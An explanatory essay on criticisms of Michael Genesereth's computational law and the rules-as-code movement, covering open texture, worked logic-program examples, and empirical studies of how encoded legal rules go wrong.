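# Criticisms of Michael Genesereth's computational law and the rules-as-code debate

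## What does Genesereth propose, and how does it relate to rules as code?

Computational law is the automation of legal analysis. Someone writes a legal rule in a formal language, and a computer works out what the rule requires in a particular case. The idea dates back at least to the 1970s. One of its main advocates is Michael Genesereth, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, which links the university's law school and computer science department. A related movement inside governments, called rules as code, wants legislation to be published in a form that computers can run. Both have drawn objections from lawyers and legal theorists. Few of the critics name Genesereth, and many are addressing the government projects or legal automation in general, so his claims need to be distinguished from the others being criticised.

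### Too many rules, too hard to read

Genesereth's CodeX white paper *Computational Law* (2015) begins with a business traveller in an unfamiliar state who wants to know whether a U-turn is legal on a particular street, and whether they may order medicine from a Canadian pharmacy or send wine to an aunt in Virginia. The law has answers, but nobody can find them in time without a lot of work or a paid expert.

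One problem is the number of rules. Federal, state and local rules all apply to the same person, along with an employer's policies and any contracts that person has signed. People agree on general principles but disagree about particular cases, so regulators write long lists of special provisions. The rules are also complex. Genesereth reprints a university lease clause that basically requires 30 days' notice to end a lease, or 24 hours in serious cases, but so many of its conditions modify other conditions that few tenants could follow it. In *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (December 2021), the text of a conference talk, he describes a flood at his home. He found that page 32 of his insurance contract covered water damage, then learned from the adjuster that page 112 removed that coverage.

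Genesereth repeats a false claim that the regulations on selling cabbage run to 26,911 words. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the code*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), credit him as an inspiration for their opening, then explain that the figure comes from an old political myth. His diagnosis still holds without this example. If people cannot find out what the law is, they cannot use it to predict the consequences of their actions. Genesereth's *Computational Law* cites legal scholars who go further, arguing that a law too obscure for citizens to understand has not given them the notice that due process requires.

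### Answers instead of documents

Genesereth, a computer scientist, regards these as information problems that information technology can reduce. Legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis already help people find the relevant text, but a specialist still has to read and apply it. Genesereth wants to automate that work, under the slogan "Answers, not documents!" *What is Computational Law?*, a short post he wrote for CodeX in 2021, counts a system as computational law if it can apply regulations to real or hypothetical cases without further input from human legal experts. The tax program TurboTax meets this test, but even a good search engine for statutes does not. The post also accepts that human lawyers will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

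The application Genesereth cares about most is compliance management, meaning software that assesses, helps with or enforces compliance with a set of rules, which need not be laws. Stanford students plan their degrees on a worksheet that shows each requirement in red until their chosen courses satisfy it, and then in blue. CodeX has also built an "Insurance Analyst", which decides whether Stanford's Cardinal Care health policy covers a claim. According to *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), one overarching rule defines "covered", and a claim meets it by satisfying one of many narrower rules for particular coverages.

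All such systems need facts, so the proposal has always relied on the growth of online data. Love and Genesereth (2005) presented electronic commerce as a promising setting because its transactions increasingly produce structured data that rules can refer to directly.

### The office example

The white paper explains the method using a small firm's rule that no manager may share an office with a direct subordinate. The encoding starts from a list of facts. John manages Ken and Kat. John and Ken are in office 22, while Jill and Kat are in office 24. Jill manages two other people, whose offices the list doesn't give.

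None of these facts mentions officemates, so the encoding has to define the word before the rule can use it. In a notation close to the one logic programmers use, the definition and the rule look like this:

```
officemate(X, Y)  if  office(X, Z)  and  office(Y, Z)  and  X ≠ Y
illegal           if  manages(X, Y)  and  officemate(X, Y)
```

The capital letters are variables, which can stand for any person or room. The condition X ≠ Y prevents everyone from counting as their own officemate. Checking compliance is then a matter of matching facts to conditions:

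1. The facts put John in office 22 and Ken in office 22.
2. John and Ken are different people, so all three conditions of the definition hold, with X as John, Y as Ken and Z as 22. John is therefore an officemate of Ken.
3. The facts also state that John manages Ken.
4. Both conditions of the house rule now hold, and the computer concludes that the arrangement is illegal.

No other pair breaks the rule. John also manages Kat, but they sit in different rooms. Jill and Kat share a room, but neither manages the other.

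The result depends on the accuracy of the list. In the white paper's introductory prose, Jill shares office 24 with Mike, whom she manages, and Kat's office is not stated. That version has two violations, but a program running on the printed list would report only one.

The computer can also use the same two sentences to produce a seating plan, by searching for arrangements from which "illegal" does not follow. Genesereth calls this working backwards. The web version of his paper prints a solution, but it leaves John and Ken together in office 22, which repeats the violation. John has to be apart from both Ken and Kat, so one correct plan keeps him in 22 and moves Ken to 24, where Kat already is. Jill can stay in 24 too, because she manages neither of them. Of the sixteen ways to assign these four people to the two rooms, four are lawful, because John can take either room, Ken and Kat must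 take the other, and Jill can go in either. The encoding doesn't limit how many people a room can hold, so the planner will accept three people in office 24 even if there isn't space for them.

A third use is to check whether the rules conflict. Suppose the firm also decides that every project must have a manager and subordinates, and that everyone on its "Skunkworks" project must work in one common room. The manager and subordinates would then be officemates, which the house rule forbids. No seating plan can satisfy all three requirements, and the computer can show this before the firm tries one.

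### Why logic, and what the user gets to see

Genesereth's case for logic programs over ordinary programming rests largely on this reuse. A program in C or Java specifies the steps a machine should perform, but not the assumptions behind them. It usually performs a single task, so a firm would need one program to check the seating plan, another to propose a new one and a third to explain the result. He grants that conventional programs run efficiently and that many people know how to write them. But he objects that they are expensive to maintain, hard to verify, and obscure the legal rule with technical details unrelated to the law.

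A logic program can explain its conclusions with little extra work. As it reasons, the system builds a derivation tree, a record of which facts and rules supported each step, and it can show that tree to the user one level at a time. If the user asks why the seating is illegal, the system can show that John manages Ken and the two are officemates. If the user then asks why they are officemates, it can show that they share office 22. Genesereth's real-world example is Portico, a prototype from the company Symbium that checks building designs against planning and building codes. When it rejects a plan, it can show the building's actual shadow line next to the permitted one and, if the architect asks, how it arrived at each figure. This is a real advantage over a bare yes or no, but a derivation tree shows only which encoded rules led to the answer, not whether those rules match the statute.

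Genesereth considered letting computers interpret the ordinary text of the law, but rejected this shortcut for two reasons. The first was that, in 2021, he thought language technology was too unreliable for anything complicated. That reason is weaker now. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, language models wrote the logic programs themselves. With guidance, OpenAI's o1 model encoded a simplified insurance contract with 100% accuracy, although other models in the tests made syntax errors that stopped their programs from running. His second reason was that natural language is itself ambiguous. In "There is a girl in the room with a telescope", the telescope may belong to the girl or to the room. Better software does not remove this ambiguity, so whoever writes the encoding, person or machine, has to pick a reading.

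Some legal provisions are hard to express in logic. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues encoded parts of the British Nationality Act. The clause making a child born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there was easy to encode. Other provisions were harder because they depend on what an official believes ("the Secretary of State is satisfied that"), hold "unless the contrary is shown", or refer to other parts of the Act. Genesereth holds that later extensions of the language have largely solved these problems. But even when logic can express a provision, a computer may not be able to decide the case by itself, since someone still has to report that the Secretary of State is satisfied.

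### A formalist view of law

Genesereth places computational law close to legal formalism, the view that cases should be decided by applying written rules as they stand. He contrasts it with legal realism, the view that legal decisions depend on judgment about interests and circumstances as well as on written rules. His approach treats written laws as definitive. It assumes that lawmakers have already put every moral and political consideration into the text, and it does not allow judges to balance the parties' interests case by case.

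Suppose a burst pipe closes every other room for a week and John and Ken have to share an office. The encoding of the office rule still yields "illegal". A strict formalist would agree, and tell the firm to amend its rule if it dislikes the outcome. A realist would expect whoever decides the matter to ask what the rule is for, perhaps to prevent favouritism or intimidation, and whether a week of sharing threatens that. Genesereth describes realism as permitting "arbitrary discretion", but most realists would not describe it that way. Much of their argument was that judges do in fact weigh such things, and that an account of law that leaves this out will predict their decisions badly.

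Because of this stance, he expects the method to suit civil-law countries best. In common-law countries such as the United States, where judges make more of the law, he would apply it to statutes that leave little room for discretion. He also leaves human users to interpret disputed words such as "vehicle".

### Rules as code

Genesereth mostly takes a written rule as finished and asks how a computer can apply it, whereas rules as code starts with the people who write the rule. The name comes from New Zealand's Better Rules team, which in 2018 spent three weeks trying to encode two existing statutes, the Rates Rebate Act and the Holidays Act. The team, which included legislative drafters, policy specialists and software developers, found that a law is difficult to encode if nobody considered encoding when drafting it.

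Mohun and Roberts distinguish two meanings of "rules as code". In the broad sense, it is an output, meaning any version of a rule that a computer can use, including the software a bank uses to check its own compliance. In the narrower sense, which they prefer, it is a way of making rules. They adopt the definition of Tim de Sousa, author of a handbook on the subject, who describes it as the process of drafting legislation, regulation and policy in "machine-consumable languages (code)". Government would produce an official encoding alongside the ordinary text. Morris (2020), in *Blawx*, likewise describes mixed teams that draft the natural-language rule and the code at the same time.

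There is still no agreed definition. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver instead places projects on a spectrum according to how far software takes over from legal text. At one end, where software takes over least, drafters tag the structure of a statute to make it easier to search. Four forms further along the spectrum matter for the debate.

Drafters encode a bill to check the draft for conditions that nothing could satisfy or cross-references to sections that do not exist. The legislature still passes ordinary text, and courts interpret it as before.

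**A government can publish code alongside the legal text** for others to build into their own systems. Germany is preparing the largest current test. According to Hesse (2026), in *Gesetze als Programmcode*, federal, state and local authorities will begin a three-year "Law as Code" trial in early 2027. Executable code will supplement the legal text, and humans will still decide cases that involve discretion. The IT-Planungsrat (2026), the council that coordinates Germany's public-sector IT, expects agencies and companies to use the code directly in their own software, so that one reference version replaces many separate translations of the law into code.

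**Delivering services.** Here an agency runs the encoding on actual cases. New Zealand's work led to a calculator that helps low-income households find out what rebate they are due on their property rates. Colpaert (2026) reports in *About rule languages and interoperability* that a Dutch government team wants to go further. It proposes that an agency publish the specification it uses to decide cases, so that anyone who receives a decision can rerun the rule and check the outcome. At present the statute is public, but the working version of the rule sits in databases, spreadsheets and custom software.

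**Giving code the force of law.** At the far end of Diver's spectrum, a legislature enacts the code itself and machines enforce it automatically. Diver notes that the vast majority of people working on rules as code do not want this, and Mohun and Roberts insist that rules as code is not about replacing judges or human discretion. They also list the legal status of encoded law as an unresolved question. This question becomes pressing once a government calls its encoding official.

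Genesereth's compliance tools fit the broad meaning of rules as code but mostly do not fit the narrow one. People outside the legislature built Portico and the Insurance Analyst by encoding rules already in force. On Diver's spectrum, the tools belong with third-party compliance systems, between drafting aids and government service delivery. Their answers have no legal effect, so an architect whose design passes Portico's checks still needs a permit. The two communities also use different languages. Kowalski and Miguel Calejo, whom Colpaert quotes, associate rules as code with Blawx, a visual tool that Morris demonstrated in 2020, and associate CodeX with Epilog, a logic programming language.

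The separation is not complete. Genesereth suggests that regulators may write more rules with fixed conditions because computers can apply them, so his method would also affect how rules are drafted. One version of his "cop in the backseat", a program that advises drivers on the law as they drive, reports their violations to the authorities. Objections to official or self-enforcing code therefore apply much more directly to these proposals than to a program that tells John and Ken they may not share a room.

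## Does keeping to well-structured rules answer the problem of open texture?

Lawyers' standard objection to automating legal analysis is that ordinary words don't settle every case in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in the late 1950s with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are harder to classify. Hart later called this feature of words open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. According to Hart, every rule has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. Deduction alone can't decide a case in the penumbra, because someone must first decide whether the thing is a vehicle.

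Genesereth uses the same rule and accepts the difficulty. He adds skateboards, baby strollers, horses and repair vehicles to the list. He raises the same doubt about "park", asking whether a helicopter breaks the rule if it hovers at 10 feet or flies over at 100.

### Why the vagueness stays

In his 2021 talk, Genesereth gives several reasons why legislators don't, or can't, solve the problem by defining "vehicle" precisely. New technology makes it unclear what old words cover, as motorised skateboards do here, and he expects autonomous cars and gene editing to cause similar problems. Politicians also leave words vague on purpose so that they can reach a compromise and leave the dispute to regulators and courts. Even a well-defined rule produces cases that most people would excuse, such as a man who speeds slightly while driving his pregnant wife to hospital. Legislators could write that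 exception into the law, but they can't foresee every such case, and a code that listed them all would be even harder to read than the ones he complains about.

Genesereth's larger concession is that computational law can't handle cases that call for analogy, because it works by deduction. Judges often decide a case by comparing it with earlier ones, and the parties may dispute both the facts and which rules apply.

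Genesereth's answer is to limit the method to cases where open texture can be "externalized or marginalized". One way is to let users judge the vague terms when they enter the facts. For example, the user decides whether a skateboard is a vehicle and ticks a box, so the program doesn't have to work it out. The other is to avoid fields where such terms are common.

Genesereth thinks keeping to well-structured rules leaves plenty to do, including building codes, export restrictions, workplace safety and health benefits. Besides civil-law systems and categorical statutes, he includes some vague rules that courts have already interpreted. Once judges have ruled one by one on whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles, strollers and horses, an encoding can combine the regulation with the rulings and treat the result as a set of fixed conditions.

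The claim about civil law is the weakest of these, because although judges in civil-law countries may have less freedom to make law, the words they apply are just as open-textured. In Switzerland, a civil-law country, the Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether a driver who unbuckles a seat belt at a red light, then buckles it again, has done so "while driving". It held that the driver had.

Genesereth also defends imperfect encodings by comparing them with Newtonian mechanics. Newton's theory is not strictly correct, but Genesereth estimates that people rely on it in 99.99% of daily life and use specialised techniques for the rest. Encoded law could be a similar approximation, with courts handling the failures. This comparison is too generous to encoded law. Physicists know where Newton's equations become inaccurate, such as near the speed of light, and can calculate the size of the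 error. Nobody can do this for a statute, and Genesereth gives no comparable figure for law. Courts can also correct a failure only if somebody brings a case, and a cyclist who believes the program's "no" and detours around the park has no reason to bring one.

### The ambulance

Letting users judge the vague words works tolerably well for a skateboard, but an ambulance causes a different problem. *Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning*, a set of unsigned research notes, uses it to test the park rule. Suppose that a programmer encodes the rule with two conditions:

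```
illegal  if  vehicle(X)  and  in_park(X)
```

An ambulance driver collecting an injured jogger answers yes to both questions, and the program outputs that the ambulance is breaking the rule. A lawyer who heard the word "ambulance" would look for an exception, either in a statute or in the purpose of the rule. The driver has nowhere to enter that word, so the program has no information it could use to detect that its answer is strange.

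An ambulance is a vehicle by any definition, so the problem here isn't vagueness. Letting the user decide whether it counts as a vehicle doesn't help unless the user knows enough law to answer "no" and get the right result. The programmer can add "and not emergency(X)" once someone thinks of it, but other cases will follow. In 1958, Lon Fuller, one of Hart's best-known critics, imagined residents who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial.

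The notes list some ways to limit the damage. Richard Susskind, who wrote an early study of legal expert systems, suggested that only lawyers should use them, since a lawyer ought to notice an odd answer. This restriction would defeat much of Genesereth's purpose, which is to help people who have no lawyer.

Leaving vague words to users creates the same tension. The British Nationality Act program of 1986 asked users whether vague conditions such as good character were met and, according to *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning* (Morris, 2020), gave them no other guidance. Someone who needs software to find out whether they can become a citizen is unlikely to know how officials judge good character. By Genesereth's own test, a computational law system should need no further input from legal experts, but this question calls for an expert's answer.

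Morris, a supporter of encoding, thinks critics hold encoded law to too high a standard. In his view, a lawyer encodes one interpretation of a law, not its true meaning, and the program is good enough if it does "no worse than a lawyer" or, for people who would otherwise get no advice, better than nothing. He admits that a lawyer can rethink a rule when a client's facts are unusual, while the code can't. His remedies include disclaimers, human advisers for difficult cases, and sometimes leaving a provision unencoded. But an adviser can help only if the program flags the case as difficult or the user realises that it is.

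### Fields where officials have few choices

The other half of the answer, staying in suitable fields, has a better defence from Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado. He held a fellowship at CodeX and says that Genesereth's efforts inspired his work. In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011), Surden argues that predictability varies from one legal context to another, so it makes little sense to ask whether law in general is predictable. He also argues that current computers can reach legal conclusions only where outcomes are already fairly predictable.

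He attributes unpredictability to the number of choices open to the official deciding a case. The official may have to choose which laws apply, how to read them, whether to make an exception and whether to reopen someone else's decision. Sometimes fixed procedures, narrow wording or a habit of restraint remove most of these choices. Outcomes then become predictable, and a program can model them.

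Income tax is his main example. TurboTax works partly because officials accept that a known set of statutes, regulations and interpretations settles what most people owe, and they don't routinely look behind those rules, though they could. This account improves on Genesereth's talk of categorical statutes because it recognizes that predictability depends on how institutions behave as well as on how legislators write. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour, for example, looks categorical, but New York also requires drivers to keep to a speed that is reasonable for the conditions, so someone driving at 60 in thick fog may still be breaking the law. Drivers can mostly rely on the posted limit because police rarely stop people who keep to it.

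Constitutional law is much less predictable. Surden cites a study in which legal experts correctly predicted 59% of US Supreme Court decisions, only a little better than chance, while a statistical model correctly predicted 75%. So an outcome can be partly predictable even when nobody can deduce it from written rules, but logic programs do not help with that kind of prediction.

Surden thinks predictable contexts probably make up a fairly small part of the law and tend to involve routine compliance by ordinary people. He also treats predictability as necessary but not sufficient for automation, and says he isn't endorsing the automation of everything that could be automated.

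### A limit that is easy to forget

Surden's argument helps Genesereth only if the people who build these systems respect the limit. Merigoux (2023), a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, doubts that they will in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*. He is one of the few critics to name Genesereth. He quotes the passage that restricts computational law to cases without much open texture, then a later one in which a walker in Maine photographs an orchid and a legal app warns them not to pick it. By the end, Genesereth calls computational law the next step in the evolution of the legal system. Merigoux objects that the limit doesn't seem to restrain Genesereth's ambition.

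The complaint is partly fair. The orchid app and the "cop in the backseat" would deal largely with well-structured rules, such as lists of protected plants, speed limits and one-way streets, so there is no outright contradiction. But people who carry a legal app everywhere will also use it in situations that the rules don't settle, and Genesereth doesn't explain how the app would recognise those situations.

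Merigoux also describes a dilemma for anyone who encodes real law, which he illustrates from the British Nationality Act project:

- **Keep the model simple.** The 1986 team assumed that vague concepts always apply, and qualified the program's answers accordingly. In effect, an applicant learns that she qualifies provided that she is of good character. This is easy to build, but much less useful if her character is the only thing in doubt.
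- **Make the model richer.** Developers can study earlier cases and add rules of thumb that turn vague concepts into concrete ones. These rules won't cover every case, and as developers add more of them the model may become impossible to run or maintain. The 1986 team deliberately avoided this.

Merigoux accepts encoding law, but he wants developers to start with identified users and a definite task, and then measure how well the result works. He mainly criticizes the all-purpose legal model that anyone can reuse for anything, which he thinks can't be precise enough for critical uses. One of his examples is a system for checking compliance with EU data protection law, which needed about a dozen software tools working together. Genesereth wants much more modest reuse from his office rules, and the dilemma has less force there.

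### Is any of the law settled?

Genesereth and Surden both need something like Hart's core of settled cases. Philip Leith, a law lecturer in Belfast, denies that lawyers can find one. His paper *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010) criticizes the British expert systems of the 1980s, not Genesereth's work, but those systems also put legal rules into logic. Leith calls law "agonistic", meaning that each side develops its position in opposition to the other's, and he imagines two litigants showing a judge contradictory printouts. On this view, an expert system is static, while the law keeps changing as people argue over it.

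His evidence comes from interviews he and John Morison conducted with barristers. One barrister said that the result of almost every case depends on the judge. Another, who worked on licensing, said that courts had already defined every word of the statute, yet breweries still paid senior counsel a great deal to argue over tiny points.

Barristers mostly see disputed cases, so these interviews are poor evidence about people who aren't in a dispute. Most drivers obey a speed limit without needing anyone to explain what it means. The licensing example is harder for Genesereth to answer, because licensing has the large body of rulings that he expects to turn vague rules into fixed ones, yet those rulings gave the parties more to argue about. Case law may stay settled only until someone has enough money at stake to challenge it.

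Tom Barraclough and colleagues, who studied rules as code in New Zealand, reject the idea of encoding only the objective rules, because they don't believe that any rule in natural language is free of interpretation. Morris describes a case that supports them. A Louisiana law prohibited anonymous phone calls that used obscene language "and threats". Most programmers would have encoded that "and" literally, without considering another reading. But in *State v. Hill* (1963), where the defendant had been obscene but hadn't threatened anyone, the state's Supreme Court read "and" as "or".

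Numerical rules can be open-textured too. In 2022, after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, a Texan who was 34 weeks pregnant got a ticket for driving in a lane reserved for cars with at least two people. She contested it, arguing that her unborn child counted as the second person.

These examples make the claim plausible, but it doesn't refute Surden's argument. Even if a rule needs interpretation, nearly everybody may interpret it the same way for decades, and Surden's argument requires only that kind of stability. Barraclough and colleagues do show that a programmer who sticks to plain rules still makes legal decisions.

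Deciding which rules are structured well enough to encode is itself a judgment. New Zealand's Better Rules team acknowledged that some rules aren't suitable for machines, and Diver, also writing about rules as code, asks who gets to decide which ones are. He thinks that any rule can be formalized, so what matters is how people do it and whom it affects. Officials may make the choice in a government project, but the developer makes it for a private compliance tool and may have a commercial reason to judge an area of law suitable.

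### Screening for vague words

That choice would be less arbitrary if lawyers could agree on which words are open-textured. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), Clement Guitton and colleagues tested for such agreement with 26 participants. For the main exercise, 20 law students worked in pairs on extracts from four European legal texts, including the EU's data protection regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights. Each student first marked the open-textured words alone, then accepted or rejected the entries on their partner's list.

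The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A score of 0 means that two people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The pairs averaged 0.24 after working alone and 0.70 after seeing each other's lists. The paper's headline result is the higher score, but the lower one matters too, because people reading alone produce quite different lists and agree much more once someone has pointed the words out.

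Between 60% and 66% of the clauses contained at least one open-textured term, depending on the list of words used. The researchers picked texts in which they expected to find many such terms, so the share might well be lower in a building code. The result also depends on how cautious the screening is. In the data protection regulation, the share was 48% when both partners had to flag a word independently, and about 75% when a flag from either partner was enough.

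So a developer can screen a statute for vague clauses, preferably with more than one reader. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025) have since used language models for this screening in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*. But two people can agree that "justice" is open-textured and still disagree about what justice requires, and the students didn't have to decide any cases. Screening would also miss the ambulance problem, which comes from an exception that the park rule doesn't mention.

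### Building permits as a practical test

Building rules are a good test of whether choosing the right field works. One of CodeX's first projects, which Surden directed, tried to put compliance checks inside the design software that architects use. According to Genesereth, the team never completed it because of limited funding. He later co-founded Symbium, which makes Portico, with Leila Banijamali and Abhijeet Mohapatra.

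Symbium's *Our Story* describes a service that lets homeowners and contractors see what they may do on a property and apply for the permit. The company names solar panels, energy storage, heat pumps, reroofing and electrical panel upgrades, and calls home decarbonisation its "initial focus". These are standard jobs on existing homes, where much of the checking concerns measurements and equipment ratings. California, where Symbium is based, also requires cities to approve most home solar systems through a nondiscretionary permit, which removes officials' choices in much the way Surden describes. None of the listed jobs resembles a new apartment block, for which planners may have to judge whether a design suits the neighbourhood. Symbium's example therefore supports the claim that the method can work in a well-chosen field, but not the broader vision of legal apps for every occasion.

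The company reports a 2025–2026 award from California Building Officials, an association whose members enforce these codes, and a 2025 prize from the United States Conference of Mayors. These awards suggest that local governments find the service useful, but they don't measure its accuracy. Measuring that would require knowing how often inspectors find violations in projects that the software passed, and how often the software rejects lawful ones. Symbium's account includes neither figure. Wrong rejections would be especially hard to count, because a homeowner who gets a "no" may drop the project.

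## How do errors get into encoded law?

An encoded rule can fail because the programmer makes a mistake in the code, because the code relies on a contestable reading of the text, or because the user enters wrong facts or leaves some out. Coding mistakes and factual errors can occur even when everybody reads the rule the same way. The office rule is open to all three kinds of error.

Suppose the programmer mistypes one letter in the definition of an officemate:

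```
officemate(X, Y)  if  office(X, Z)  and  office(Y, W)  and  X ≠ Y
```

Z and W can now stand for different rooms, so the program counts any two people with offices as officemates. Because of this slip, it wrongly reports a violation by John and Kat, who sit in different rooms. Now suppose the code is as intended, but Ken uses office 22 in the mornings and John uses it in the afternoons. The program counts them as officemates, and the firm's staff could reasonably disagree. The facts can also be wrong, as when Genesereth's printed list left out Mike's desk in Jill's office and the program missed a violation.

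Formal checking can catch slips in the code. A programmer writes a specification of exactly what the program should do, then proves mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code that suits such proofs. M++ also follows the tax code clause by clause, which should make the two easier to compare. But the specification is somebody's reading of the law. If it treats mornings and afternoons as sharing, a program that does the same will pass, whether or not that reading is right. A proof also can't detect missing input, as when the user forgot Mike.

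According to *Catala* (2021), which presents another language for encoding law, programmers at French agencies turn a written specification into code, often without going back to the statute. A misreading in the specification can then reach the public even if the code follows the specification correctly. Catala's designers want lawyers to review the code as programmers write it.

### How many speeding tickets?

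In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at Stanford in 2013, Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and two colleagues tested whether a speed limit, which seems unambiguous, can be read in more than one way. They were studying automated law enforcement, not Genesereth's proposal, but his "cop in the backseat" would have to apply speed limits too.

In an experiment described in *Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Working separately, 52 programmers each wrote a program to count speeding violations and issue mock tickets. They were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Some were told to implement "the letter of the law", while others worked from a written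 specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

For the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second, and a driver stays 3 miles per hour over the limit for ten minutes. If the programmer treats each reading as an offence, the program issues 600 tickets. If the programmer treats the whole stretch as one offence, it issues one ticket, and if the programmer allows the small margin that police usually overlook, it issues none.

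Only the third programmer departs from the letter of the law. The other two disagree about when one offence ends and the next begins, which rarely mattered when an officer took a single radar reading. Careful programming can't settle that question. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers warned against outsourcing such choices, because they should be made by someone with the authority to make rules. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who wanted a back door for herself.

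Sometimes the gap between a clear rule and the technology that enforces it is deliberate, as *Inside Baseball* (2026) finds in its study of automated ball and strike calls.

### Same training, different code

The West Point programmers had no legal training. In *Encoding legislation*, a study of rules as code, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) looked at whether people with legal training would produce matching code for statutes already in force.

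Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on an encoding project, converted parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into a language called Turnip. In Turnip, a coder names each condition as an "atom", usually a statement that is either true or false, and then combines the atoms into if-then rules. In the first week the assistants worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, including those for research or study and for reporting the news. In the second week they met for two hours to agree on a list of atoms, then separately encoded the sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They had up to 7.5 hours each week.

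The researchers compared each pair of coders with this measure:

```
similarity = items both coders used / average number of items per coder
```

In the first week, for example, one coder wrote 60 atoms and another wrote 47. Their score of 11.54% means that they had about six atoms in common. The researchers scored the files as submitted, then again after tidying them by hand. The averages were:

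| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise from 4.27% to 57.64% measures the similarity of atoms, which the coders had just spent two hours agreeing on, though the paper's introduction describes it as the similarity of encoded rules. Complete rules barely became more alike until the researchers tidied them. The researchers caution that the two weeks covered different sections, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and that three people are too few to generalise from.

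But the low scores probably exaggerate the disagreement. Tidying mostly meant standardising capital letters and verb tenses, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that wouldn't run. None of this should change what the law requires. Even two tidy encodings can look different and give the same answers, because "if A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. To find out how much the coders really disagreed, the researchers would have had to run all three encodings on the same facts and count the conflicting answers.

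Other differences did need legal judgment. One coder made "research or study" a single atom, while another split it into several. Witt and colleagues prefer the split because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. Either purpose is enough for the exception, so both versions should give the same result if the user answers correctly, but the single question gives less guidance on what to consider. A difference that looks more serious involves the matters that the Act says a decision-maker "shall" consider. One of the three coders wrote them as plain facts instead of obligations, so a program built that way couldn't report that somebody had failed to consider one.

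For these problems the researchers propose "legal alignment", a process for bringing an encoding closer to the meaning that courts give the statute. The coder works through these steps:

1. Read the provision and pick out its conditions.
2. Read it again in the context of the whole Act.
3. Consider what Parliament was trying to achieve.
4. If the meaning is still unclear, apply the courts' standard principles for reading statutes.
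5. Return to the text and start writing the code.
6. Test the code, for example against cases that courts have decided.

Some questions remain open even then, such as whether a news report gave "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work. The coders marked these with an asterisk to show that a person must decide.

Testing against decided cases matters most, because those cases are the closest thing to correct answers. The researchers did only preliminary testing. A coder also cannot ask an Australian court to approve an encoding in advance, because courts there rule only on actual disputes.

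### Confident teams, wrong advice

In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues did check the answers. They recruited 19 computer scientists (students or recent graduates) and six law students, and formed 15 teams. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a law student, and the other nine had only computer scientists, working alone or in pairs. Each team had up to five hours to turn an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that advises the public.

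The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including child support, alimony, debts from fraud, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Judges disagree about how to assess undue hardship, but nobody disputes that each debt must be considered separately. Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each type of team.

If a woman owes both child support and student loans, some tools would report that bankruptcy can't cancel the child support, then stop before any questions about the loans. She would never learn that a court might cancel the loans. Several teams also believed that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One computer scientist said this "doesn't seem right", but thought it was the correct reading of the text.

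The law students described the law correctly when they talked about it, but most of the mistakes arose when they passed it on to their partners. They wrote outlines or flowcharts that didn't always specify what should happen after each answer, so the partners had to guess. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. The successful mixed team kept returning to both the law and the code, and its law student eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to a program.

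Six of the nine computer science teams handled undue hardship by asking users whether it applied to them. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out. The law students recognised the ambiguity, but five of the six mixed teams made the courts' tests stricter so that they would be easier to encode. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it.

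Yet 84% of the computer scientists and 67% of the law students would have put their tool on a website offering legal advice to the public. 79% of the computer scientists would still have let court clerks use the tools to decide cases, but none of the law students would. The West Point programmers were much warier, perhaps because they were asked about driving under their own programs.

Escher and colleagues criticise legal software in general. The failure rate in their experiment weakens the assumption that choosing a clear rule, or adding a lawyer to the team, is enough to prevent errors. But they compare the experiment to hackathons and small nonprofit projects, and warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules, so the rate isn't an estimate for Symbium or TurboTax.

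Genesereth could also point out that these teams built ordinary web applications, in which the programmer decides the order of the steps. A logic program could give each kind of debt its own rule:

```
survives(D)  if  fraud_debt(D)
survives(D)  if  support_debt(D)
survives(D)  if  student_loan(D)  and  not undue_hardship(D)
```

The computer can apply these rules to every debt D, in any order, and get the same result. This structure would make it harder to forget the student loans after finding child support, but a programmer who believed in the student-loan loophole could encode it just as easily. Missing facts can also cause errors. In many logic programs, "not" means only that the program can't establish something from the facts it has. Unless the program requires an answer, a user who skips the hardship question gets the same result as someone who faces no hardship.

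### TurboTax

Genesereth repeatedly cites TurboTax as an example of encoded law that ordinary people already use. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who criticizes legal automation more broadly, objects that such tools can mislead users and limit their remedies. If he is right, a user may rely on a wrong answer and then struggle to get compensation.

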